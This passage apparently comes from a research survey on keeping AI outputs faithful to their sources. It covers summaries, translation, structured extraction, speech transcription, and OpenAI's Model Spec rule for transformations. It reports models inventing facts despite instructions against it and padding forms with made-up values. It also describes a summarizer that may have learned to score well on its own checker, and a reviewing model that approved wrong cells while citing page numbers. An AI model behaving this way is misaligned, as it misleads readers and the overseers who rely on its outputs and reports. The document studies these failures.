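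A summarizing model can often alert readers that a source may be outdated just by including its date. If the document is dated 2012, a summary that begins "In 2012, the committee recommended" is faithful and shows readers that the advice may have changed. The model would need outside information only to say that the committee has since withdrawn the advice.

### Can a model add only true things?

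The permissive position needs a model that can separate its true additions from its false ones. Cao and colleagues built a classifier to do this for entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers. It uses two probabilities for each entity e in a summary. A language model first estimates how likely e is given c, the rest of the summary. Another model then estimates how likely e is given both c and the source S:

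$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c) \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S)$$

If an entity has several tokens, each probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A source can make a fact likely without stating it. In an example from a study by Cao and colleagues, an article about Mr Juncker and European asylum quotas makes "European Commission President" a likely description of him. Another summary in the study placed a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe", when it had happened at the Lindt Cafe. Nothing in the article should make "Waverley" likely. The study found that false entities tended to have a low probability both with and without the source, while true ones usually had a high probability with the source, whether or not it contained them.

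The classifier gives each entity the majority label among the 30 most similar entities that people have labelled. It measures similarity by the two probabilities and by whether the entity appears in the source. Context-aware decoding penalizes anything the model could have guessed without the source, but the classifier can accept such a claim if it is true.

They labelled the entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, a model from 2019:

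| Entity in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article, true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article, false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the additions were true (441 of 862). The classifier was right about whether an entity was true 90.95% of the time, compared with 85.76% for the best earlier method. But a classifier that accepted every entity would have done nearly as well as the earlier method, because about 85% of the entities in the test were true. Cao and colleagues had left out the 55 misrepresentations.

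Cao and colleagues also report an F₁ score, averaged over true and false entities, of 81.8%. If the test set had the same mix of entities as the whole dataset, the two figures imply that the classifier caught about two-thirds of the false entities, and that about seven in ten of the entities it flagged were false. If a summarizer deleted every addition the classifier flagged, the false share of its remaining additions would fall from 49% to between 24% and 30%, depending on how many true additions it deleted by mistake.

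One of the study's examples of a true addition contains an error. A summary states that "Oscar-winning actress Keira Knightley" and the British musician James Righton married in France. Cao and colleagues confirmed his nationality and the country, neither of which the article stated directly. But Knightley had been nominated for an Oscar and had not won one. The classifier judges entities, so it can accept every name and place in a sentence that makes a false claim about them.

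Cao and colleagues then trained a summarizer with a penalty for entities that the classifier judged false. With a mild penalty, the share of entities judged true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.1 to 44.6. The share judged to be true additions also rose, from 21.4% to 24.0%, so the summarizer had not simply stopped adding things. However, the same classifier supplied the penalty and the judgments behind these percentages, so the summarizer may partly have learned to score well on it, as Roit and colleagues' model did with an NLI model. Scores from DAE, a separate checker, also rose from 34.6 to 37.3, but DAE measures faithfulness to the source and can't confirm that the additions were true.

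A high probability also reflects what a model learned in training, which may be out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, but a model trained before then would still give a high probability to "European Commission President" as a description of him. Newer models have learned more facts than BART, and in GPT-5's summaries, up to 73% of the sentences that the source did not support may have been true, which would still leave more than a quarter untrue.

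### Additions that the prompt forbade

Developers who choose the strict rule can't rely on models to follow it either. *Faithful by Design* covers summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of 200 completed clinical trials, for healthcare providers, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment. The models were instructed to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

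An annotator scored 51 of the results on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy. An average of 1.55 means that at least 45% of the results received the lowest score for unsupported claims and at most 28% received the highest. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on this dimension, possibly because plain language requires more rewording and explanation.

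These scores come from a single annotator, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed. They also don't distinguish true additions from false ones. The paper's example of an unsupported claim is a sentence explaining how a drug works when the trial record doesn't explain it. Such a sentence could be correct, and a patient might welcome it.

The study's NLI model did not help find these claims. Its entailment scores had a correlation of −0.06 with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims, which is indistinguishable from zero. The small model had to compare each sentence with a whole trial record, the kind of input that made earlier NLI models unreliable. That may explain the result better than the paper's explanation that a plausible claim can pass if it doesn't contradict the record, since an NLI model should label such a claim neutral.

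### What false claims do to readers' memories

Unsupported claims can affect even people who already know what the source contains. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the analysis included 328 adults, who each watched one of two animated clips, one with a stop sign at the junction and the other with a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test.

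When asked which sign had been in the video, 83.6% of people who had read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. The misled group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Participants correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or night 96.6% of the time, so the misled group had not simply forgotten the video.

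A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a share m of people answer from the summary, and the rest answer from memory and are right with probability b. For the accurate and misleading summaries,

$$m + (1-m)\,b = 0.836 \qquad (1-m)\,b = 0.448$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m ≈ 0.39, and b is then about 0.73. On this model, about four in ten people went by the summary instead of their own memory. The model assumes that a wrong summary is as persuasive as a right one, which may not be true.

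The experiment tested false claims that contradicted the video, so it isn't evidence that true additions do harm. The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves by editing AI-written summaries, so the result doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes would change what people remember. In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the clips, with instructions not to invent facts. Twelve still contained invented material, such as extra vehicles, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

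An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than people in the control and honest conditions, and the difference could have been due to chance. People who talked with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Participants in that experiment could answer "unsure", which may have kept some of them from guessing based on the summary.

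Most people who read a summary haven't seen the source, so they can't correct the summary from memory. They would presumably also remember a true addition as part of the source, which is the misattribution proponents of the strict position warn about.

### Marking what comes from elsewhere

A person or program must recognize an addition before marking it, and even careful readers disagree about what counts as one. In a study by You and Guo, annotators with biomedical science degrees and fact-checking experience decided whether each sentence simplified the abstract or introduced new content. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.43. Two experts who had closely studied Srikanth and Li's news articles reached 0.75. But when crowdworkers did the same task, the kappa between their majority labels and the experts' labels was only 0.37.

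Models have trouble with this too, as Tamber and colleagues' judge did with the "benign" label. A summarizer that marks only a few of its additions could mislead readers more than one that marks none, because someone who sees "not in the source" beside two sentences will assume the others are in the source.

A developer could avoid much of this problem by using one prompt to write a summary under the strict rule and another to write notes with definitions, corrections and warnings. The program would then not have to classify each sentence as summary or note. A strict checker could reject any additions in the summary, and a second checker with access to reference works could review the notes. The result would read somewhat less smoothly, since a definition is easiest to use right beside the unfamiliar word.

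Readers also have to pay attention to the labels. *First Impressions* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, although it studied AI summaries shown with user reviews, not labels on single sentences. Most participants were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them as less influential than the reviews. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The paper suggests that disclosures meant to make people more sceptical may not work, because people can distrust a summary without noticing how much it influenced them.

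A label on an addition is meant to show readers where the fact came from, and it could do that even if it doesn't make anyone more sceptical. But readers may remember the fact and forget the label, so a developer who relies on labels should test both whether readers notice the label at the time and what they attribute to the source a day later.

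## Does the same rule fit translation and extraction?

Translation and extraction each need their own version of the rule. A summary follows the rule if its source entails every claim it makes. A translation must also entail every claim in the source, because its readers expect the whole text. An extracted value must appear in the source or follow from it by a stated calculation.

If D is the source, T the translation and K the permitted background knowledge, a translation has to meet two conditions:

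$$D \cup K \models t \quad \text{for every claim } t \text{ in } T$$

$$T \cup K \models d \quad \text{for every claim } d \text{ in } D$$

"Pain scores fell in 66 of the 120 adults" is a faithful summary of the ibuprofen source. A French translation containing only that sentence would fail because it would leave out the nausea, the funding and the length of the trial.

A good translation and its source must entail each other, but that isn't enough. In a passage about 120 people, a translator could replace "66 of them" with "55% of them" and meet this requirement, since 66 is the only whole number of people that rounds to 55%. An editor would probably still send the sentence back. Entailment also doesn't account for tone, so a rude letter and a polite one could pass as translations of each other.

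### Additions and omissions as errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for assessing translations, counts addition (content that the source lacks), omission (source content that the translation lacks) and mistranslation among its accuracy errors. Annotators mark each error in the text and give it a type and a severity. The annotators in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) marked additions only in the translation and omissions only in the source, because the affected content doesn't appear in the other text. A mistranslation usually both adds and omits content. If "nausea" becomes "dizziness", the translation gains a false claim and loses a true one.

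In practice, evaluators tolerate some of these departures. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) groups additions with overtranslation, where the translation is more specific than the original. It tells annotators not to mark every omission or overtranslation, because a good translation often needs "not maximum but optimal accuracy".

Neural translation systems, the specialised models used before general language models, sometimes made much cruder additions. Raunak and colleagues (2021) and Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) studied translations that had little or no connection to their sources. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) follows them in calling these detached hallucinations, and grades them from strongly to fully detached. Guerreiro and colleagues also described "oscillatory" hallucinations, in which a system keeps repeating the same words. A reader can spot those without knowing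 the source language.

Language models tend to make smaller and more plausible additions. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe cases from their work at Language Weaver, a translation software company. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's program. An Italian translation described "a view of the sea" as breathtaking. Vasileva and Sim call these additions "minimally detached" because all but a word or two of the translation comes from the source.

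Such additions are hard to detect automatically. Vasileva and Sim used a program that matches each word of a translation to a word in the source and flags any two or more neighbouring words without a match. On 197 English sentences translated into Italian, it caught 17 of the 22 additions that translators had marked and missed five, each a single word long. It also raised 59 false alarms, often because one English word needs several in Italian, as in a correct three-word translation of "get".

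### How often language models add or drop content

Additions and omissions make up a small share of the translation errors in two recent evaluations. *LQM* (2026) reports MQM annotations of translations by six language models between English and seven Arabic dialects. Additions were 7.4% of the errors, omissions 5.8%, and mistranslations 60%. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers two texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Additions were 3% to 5% of the errors in that evaluation, and omissions were about 2%.

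These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a reader will meet an addition. The Galen translations averaged 5.7 errors per passage for one text and 8.8 for the other. Multiplying these averages by the shares gives about 0.3 additions and 0.15 omissions per passage. However, Galen's technical Greek is much harder than most material, and the two texts had only 17 additions in total.

Omissions were more prominent in a study of newer models. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali. They compared each result with three published human translations, using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. If c is the embedding of the model's translation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are those of the human ones and r̄ is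 their average, then

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - \bar r \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert r_i - \bar r \rVert}$$

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the average as a typical human one. Three judge models examined the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5, about 18% of the total. The most common major error was omitted or truncated text.

Most of the unusual translations were acceptable. Between 1.5 and 2.0, the judges considered about 80% valid variations and found major errors in 7.9%. Above 3.0, 51.6% had major errors. The judges didn't examine the other 82% of translations, so the study gives no overall error rate. The method may also detect omissions more easily than additions, because a missing sentence should change an embedding far more than an extra word like "breathtaking".

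Models can still invent whole translations when they know little of the source language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that this was common for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. For medical conversations, models often invented translations for the entire set. Some were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and some contained misinformation. A health worker who doesn't speak the language would have no way to notice.

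### Translated Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia's editors found unsupported content in articles that people had translated with language models. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, the translators received stipends from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences without a source. An article about the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs citing unrelated material, and a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page that didn't mention the family.

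A translated encyclopedia article has to be faithful to the original article and supported by the works it cites. If the French article cites the wrong page, a faithful translation should repeat the mistake, but Wikipedia can't accept it. The editors chose to judge translations against the cited works. An OKA translator who receives four warnings in six months for content that "fails verification" is blocked if an editor finds another example. OKA added a step in which a second language model compares each translation with the original. That could catch a swapped source or an added sentence, but not a bad citation already in the original.

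Lebleu's check shows that the errors weren't confined to a few hand-picked articles, but it was too small to estimate how common they were. The translators may also be partly to blame, since other editors complained that many had poor English and didn't read through their work.

### What translators add on purpose

Human translators add things too. In 1986, the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed the explicitation hypothesis, which holds that translations tend to spell out what their originals leave implicit, even where the grammar of the new language doesn't require it. If that is right, banning every added word would make a normal part of good translation an error.

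Vasileva and Sim found that language models do this too. "NSW government architect" became the architect of the government of New South Wales in Italian, and "A&E" became the Italian term for an emergency room. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators approved all three. Expanding the abbreviations is easy to defend, because the original readers knew what they meant and the translation tells Italian readers the same thing. In the formula, K has to include what the original readers knew.

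"Al's shop" is riskier, since Al's could be a bar, and only the rest of the document can show which it is. Similarly, adding "North Korea's" before "missile program" would be a fair explicitation if the previous sentence had named North Korea. A checker that compares one sentence at a time can't tell a helpful explicitation from an invention in cases like these. Explicitation accounted for only 3 of the 59 false alarms in Vasileva and Sim's test.

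Grammar sometimes forces a translator to add information. "My cousin is a doctor" doesn't reveal the cousin's sex, but an ordinary German translation does, because the translator must choose between "Mein Cousin ist Arzt" for a man and "Meine Cousine ist Ärztin" for a woman. German also has a formal and an informal word for "you", so a translator from English must choose one, and a translator into English usually has to drop the distinction. Any ordinary translation of such a sentence therefore adds or drops information. The translator can look for evidence elsewhere in the document, and if there is none, a program can offer both versions.

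The debate over helpful additions in summaries also applies to translation, but some settings forbid such additions. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require a complete and accurate interpretation "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". If a witness says "Al's" and the interpreter says "Al's shop", the lawyers may never learn that the witness was vague. If the interpreter just says "Al's", the lawyers can ask the witness what it is, which a reader of a translated novel cannot do.

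State rules for court interpreters differ slightly. Florida courts' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) also forbids "summarizing", so even a faithful summary of a witness's answer would break it. Iowa courts' *Interpreters' Code of Conduct* (2017) calls for the "closest natural equivalent" and forbids adding to the meaning, which leaves more room for an interpreter who needs three words to translate one.

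### Why a required field invites an invented value

An extraction program usually fills in a form. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields, the type of value each one takes and sometimes the permitted values. The model returns a record that fits the schema, usually in a text format called JSON. A researcher collecting data on painkiller trials might want these fields from the ibuprofen source:

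| Field | Correct value | Evidence in the source | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 120 | "120 adults" | Copy the number |
| Length in days | 56 | "eight weeks" | Multiply weeks by 7 |
| Share improved | 0.55 | "120 adults" and "66 of them" | Divide |
| Control group | Not stated | None | Give no value without evidence |

If the schema requires "yes" or "no" for the control group and the source doesn't mention one, the model can't return a valid record that the source supports.

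Some software enforces the schema while the model writes, by blocking any text that would break it. If p(v) is the model's original probability for a value v, and V is the set of permitted values, then in the simplest case the new probability is

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)}$$

Suppose the model gives "not stated" a probability of 90%, "yes" 8% and "no" 2%. If the schema doesn't permit "not stated", the probability of "yes" rises to 80%. If the model then outputs "yes", the record doesn't show the researcher that "not stated" had been the most probable answer.

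A prompt can cause the same error without enforcement. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models to give the first value on the schema's list of permitted values when they can't find a required value and the schema has no default. On the ibuprofen source, a model that followed this instruction would report a control group whenever the developer had listed "yes" before "no".

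Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the form contributes to invented values. Thirteen models received social media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. With a form that required an answer, it invented one in all 40. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented none.

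The results for most of the other models are less informative about the form's effect, because these models usually invented a reaction whatever the format. All nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so every time the form required a reaction, in 65% to 100% of prose trials, and in 60% to 100% of trials with the "insufficient evidence" option. The inputs were unanswerable by design, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary documents.

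The type of field also mattered. In another test, Usman used records of customer calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. That was honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat it as a failure.

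### Null values and short lists

The simplest remedy is to let every field be empty. JSON has a null value for this, but it is ambiguous. In the control-group field, it could mean that the trial had no control group, that the source doesn't mention one, or that the model missed it. Giving the field the options "yes", "no" and "not stated" is clearer.

Empty fields also let an evaluator separate inventions from omissions, which need different remedies. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as giving a value when the correct one is null, and an omission as leaving out a field when a correct value exists. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), models were generally more likely to extract inaccurate data than to wrongly mark data as unreported, so researchers may need to check filled fields more carefully than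 empty ones.

A minimum length for a list causes much the same trouble as a required field. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents and asked for items such as the requests in an email. They looked at documents with fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five:

| Schema | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
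| Minimum stated | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

The 90.1% is unsurprising, since the software almost rules out shorter lists. The "N/A" result is more worrying, because the models could have filled the spare places with "N/A" and still padded half the lists. When the stated minimum came with a line telling the models to list fewer items if necessary, the effect disappeared on average. But the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema had no minimum. As with summaries, fewer unsupported items meant more omissions.

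Many extraction programs also send a record back to the model with an error message when it doesn't fit the schema. Barali and Paudel tried this on lists that were too short for the schema. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%, so the retry made many correct lists wrong.

### Source spans and evidence pointers

A stricter remedy is to accept only spans, which are exact stretches of the source's text. A program can enforce this with a simple search, which blocks any name or number that the source doesn't contain. But an exact span can still be the wrong answer. One email in Barali and Paudel's data contained a single request, but Qwen3.5-9B returned three, including the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across the study, 46.6% of the surplus entries under a stated minimum passed a check that they occurred in the source.

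If the ibuprofen form asked for the size of the control group, "66" would pass the same check. A better test turns the field and its value into a claim, "The control group had 66 participants", and checks whether the source entails it. An entailment model or a judge model can do this, though either will sometimes be wrong. Extraction therefore still needs the entailment rule, and the span helps the checker find the relevant passage.

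An evidence pointer records where a value came from, such as a page number or a box drawn around the words. A reviewer can then check a value without searching the whole document. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, scored these boxes on business documents. A pointer counted only if the value was right and the box overlapped the correct one well enough:

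$$\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}} \ge 0.5$$

The best system scored 46.4% on this test, but 84.9% when it only had to give the right page. Boxes around single words are small, so a box that is slightly off can fail the overlap test. Some of the boxes that failed may still have been useful to a reviewer.

A pointer can also make a wrong value look checked. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped entries between columns and between rows in a table of extracted data, making 40 cells wrong, and then asked a language model to review it. The model detected none of the errors and gave page numbers for the cells it had wrongly approved. Software should therefore confirm that the page contains the evidence before showing the pointer.

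### Dates, units and other conversions

A strict span rule would reject the 56 days and the 0.55 in the ibuprofen table, because neither number is in the source. Databases need consistent formats, so developers have to permit some conversion, called normalization. The developer should state each conversion in advance, and the record should keep the original words beside the result so that a reviewer can repeat the conversion.

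Some conversions need information that the source may not give. "03/04/2026" is 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. "Eight weeks" is exactly 56 days, but "two months" could be from 59 to 62 days. A rule that turns two months into 60 days adds precision that the source doesn't have, and the researcher should at least know that the program did this.

Benchmarks differ in which mismatches they accept. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to a standard format before comparing them, but otherwise allow few differences. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for "United States" where the answer key has "American". It also marks "American country music artist" as wrong when the source supports only "country music artist". The nationality is a plausible addition within a single field, and a program that checks only the format would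 accept it.

### Error rates in 2026

Models now nearly always return records in the right format, but the values are less reliable. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models, and the best matched the answer key on 83.0% of values from ordinary text. The best result was 67.2% for text that software had read from page images, and 23.7% for meeting transcripts. The score also penalised different wording and correct items in the wrong order, so many of the errors weren't inventions.

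Zhang and colleagues used 370 business documents with 4,869 pages. Their F₁ score combines the precision and recall of the returned values.

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 87.9% | 27.9% |

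The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, so the product's lead needs independent confirmation. The drop on long documents came mainly from missing records, since many systems stopped before the end of a long list. The researchers describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic error on dense forms. The F₁ score combines such inventions with misread and missing values, so it doesn't measure how common the inventions were.

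Mistakes in the answer keys may also distort these comparisons. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in the keys of every existing structured-output dataset its researchers examined.

Rereading the source seems to make extraction more accurate. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 12 rows of results from a cancer trial in one pass, eight rows contained an error and two were missing. A system that used the same model but reread the trial paper to correct its first answers got all 12 right. This was one table, which the system's developers chose as an illustration, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit usually is.

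### Speech transcription

A transcript has to meet the same two conditions as a translation, with a recording as its source. If nobody is speaking, the right output is no text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

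Later research has concentrated on clips without speech, where any text is an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that a modified version cut these inventions by over 80% without making speech recognition less accurate. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues lowered the rate on their own clips from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model.

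None of these tests shows whether the 1% rate for real speakers has fallen. Even a rare invention can end up in a summary, because a summarizer that receives only the transcript will treat the invented sentence as part of its source. A checker that compares the summary with the transcript will accept it, and only someone who checks the recording can find the mistake.

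## Is following from the input a workable alignment property?

Requiring a model's output to follow from its input is workable for a single task. Developers can state the requirement precisely, check it roughly and come close to meeting it. But it doesn't make a model truthful, and a model that meets it can still mislead readers.

An alignment property is workable here if people can state it, check it and achieve it. "Use only words that appear in the source" is easy to state, check and achieve, but it is still a poor choice because it would forbid "Pain fell in 55% of participants" and permit any misleading arrangement of copied words. "Benefit the reader" is a better goal, but two people could argue indefinitely about whether a summary had met it.

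A full statement of the source rule specifies the source D, the permitted background knowledge K, the intended readers, and whether D or K takes priority when they conflict. Few developers specify all of these, but they could. Checking compliance is harder, because people disagree about borderline claims and even good judge models miss over a quarter of the unfaithful sentences in difficult summaries. No current model avoids unsupported claims entirely, but a developer could plausibly reduce their rate to about 2% by deleting every sentence a good judge model flags.

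The rule is attractive mainly because an auditor can check compliance using only the source and the output, without examining the model's training or reasoning. The auditor also doesn't need a settled view of what is true or good. Two doctors who disagree about whether ibuprofen helps knees can still agree that the source reports improvement in 66 people. Because neither text changes, someone else can repeat the audit ten years later, even if the facts about the world have changed.

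### Truthfulness as the alternative

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a much broader standard, that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The paper distinguishes truthfulness, which means asserting only what is true, from honesty, which means asserting only what one believes. An auditor can check truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world, but would have to find out what the system believes to check its honesty.

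Their proposal needs clear standards, institutions that can judge whether systems meet them, and systems that do meet them. These correspond closely to stating, checking and achieving. They worry most about the institutions, because political interests could capture a body that rules on what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda. The source rule largely avoids this danger because someone still has to decide what a document supports, but not whether the document is right.

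A claim passes Rashkin and colleagues' test if it is true when prefixed with "According to the source." A faithful summary is therefore a truthful report about one document. Faithfulness is easier to check than general truthfulness because the checker needs only that document.

Faithfulness and truthfulness can conflict when a summary leaves out the attribution. If a web page gives the wrong year for Google's founding, a summary that repeats it as fact is faithful to the page, but a model that knows the right year has arguably stated a negligent falsehood. "The page dates Google's founding to 2001" meets both standards.

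### Why formal logic doesn't settle the question

If a developer writes the rule in formal logic, whether a program can check it without error depends on the logic. In propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", a program can always get an answer by trying every combination of true and false. With 30 statements there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Other methods are usually much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

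First-order logic adds "all" and "some", which we need to represent almost any real document. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every case of entailment in it. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if the source entails the claim, but the search may never end if it doesn't. To reject an addition, a summary checker would have to establish that the source doesn't entail it.

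More restricted logics guarantee an answer, and databases rely on them, but someone must first translate the English into logic. For "Two stopped early because of nausea", the translator has to decide whether "because" reports a cause or just the participants' own explanation. Such decisions can determine whether a claim follows, and they are the human judgments the developer hoped to avoid. Entailment in ordinary language depends on these judgments, so a checker can be no more exact than the people who make them.

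### OpenAI's rule for restricted text

OpenAI has used a version of the source rule as a safety boundary. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, limits what they may write on sensitive subjects but makes an exception for text that a user supplies directly. A model may translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify or reformat such text, even if it would normally refuse to write anything like it. In one example, the model should comply when a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers.

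The output must come from text the user supplies. A title or web address is not enough, because the model would then have to find the restricted material itself. The model may not add restricted material, refine dangerous details, infer missing parts or correct instructions meant to cause harm.

OpenAI justifies the exception on the grounds that someone who already has a text gains little new capability from a transformed version, and that ordinary software can do many of the same conversions. There are also legitimate reasons to process sensitive text, such as content moderation.

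OpenAI's rule is looser than faithfulness because it only limits additions of restricted content. A model that added "Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug" to a summary would be unfaithful but wouldn't break the rule. The rule also seems stricter, because a model may not infer missing parts of restricted content, while a faithful summary can contain inferences. If two passages together imply a dangerous detail that neither states, a faithful summary could state it, but a model following the rule presumably should not.

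The argument that users gain little is stronger under the reader-based definition of entailment than under strict implication. A person can know Euclid's axioms without knowing the theorems they strictly imply, so a model that could output anything its input strictly implied might tell users a great deal. Under the reader-based definition, the output contains only what a reader of the text would conclude anyway. Translation is an awkward case because it gives people who can't read the original access to its content. OpenAI responds that other tools can translate it too.

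OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and the rule against restricted additions has the highest rank, so neither users nor developers can override it, even for a good reason such as research. A user who wants ordinary background in a summary can just ask for it. This division seems sensible, because a reader who asks for a definition of "artery" won't be misled by getting one, but asking for a dangerous detail doesn't make it safer.

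The transformation rule described above comes from the 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

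To follow a user's intent, a summarizing model may need to add claims that faithfulness to the source would rule out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition of the Model Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If an earlier conversation showed that the user is ten years old, the model could reasonably infer that she would want "artery" explained, even though the article being summarized doesn't define it.

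Models may not follow a published rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually written for behaviour up to three months ahead, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. OpenAI now publishes test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible, with a few examples for each. A few examples can show that a model misunderstands the transformation rule, but not how often it breaks the rule when users try to make it do so.

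Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. When Anthropic introduced the document, it conceded that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it keeps a few for especially high-stakes behaviour. But it objects that models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anyone can test the source rule by comparing a summary with its source, but a model that applied the rule rigidly would summarize a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction notice its user had pasted in a separate message.

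### Conformal factuality

An ordinary checker judges each claim but comes with no guarantee about how often it is wrong. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to get such a guarantee by deleting claims. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a safe threshold for new cases. They tested it on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, judging claims against a correct reference. For a summary, the source can serve as the reference.

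The developer first collects n sources of the kind the model will summarize, has the model summarize them, and splits each summary into claims. A scoring method, such as an entailment model or a count of how often a claim recurs across several versions of the summary, gives each claim a confidence score above 0. People then label each claim as supported or not. For summary i, let rᵢ be the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there are none. Removing every claim that scores rᵢ or less would make that summary faithful.

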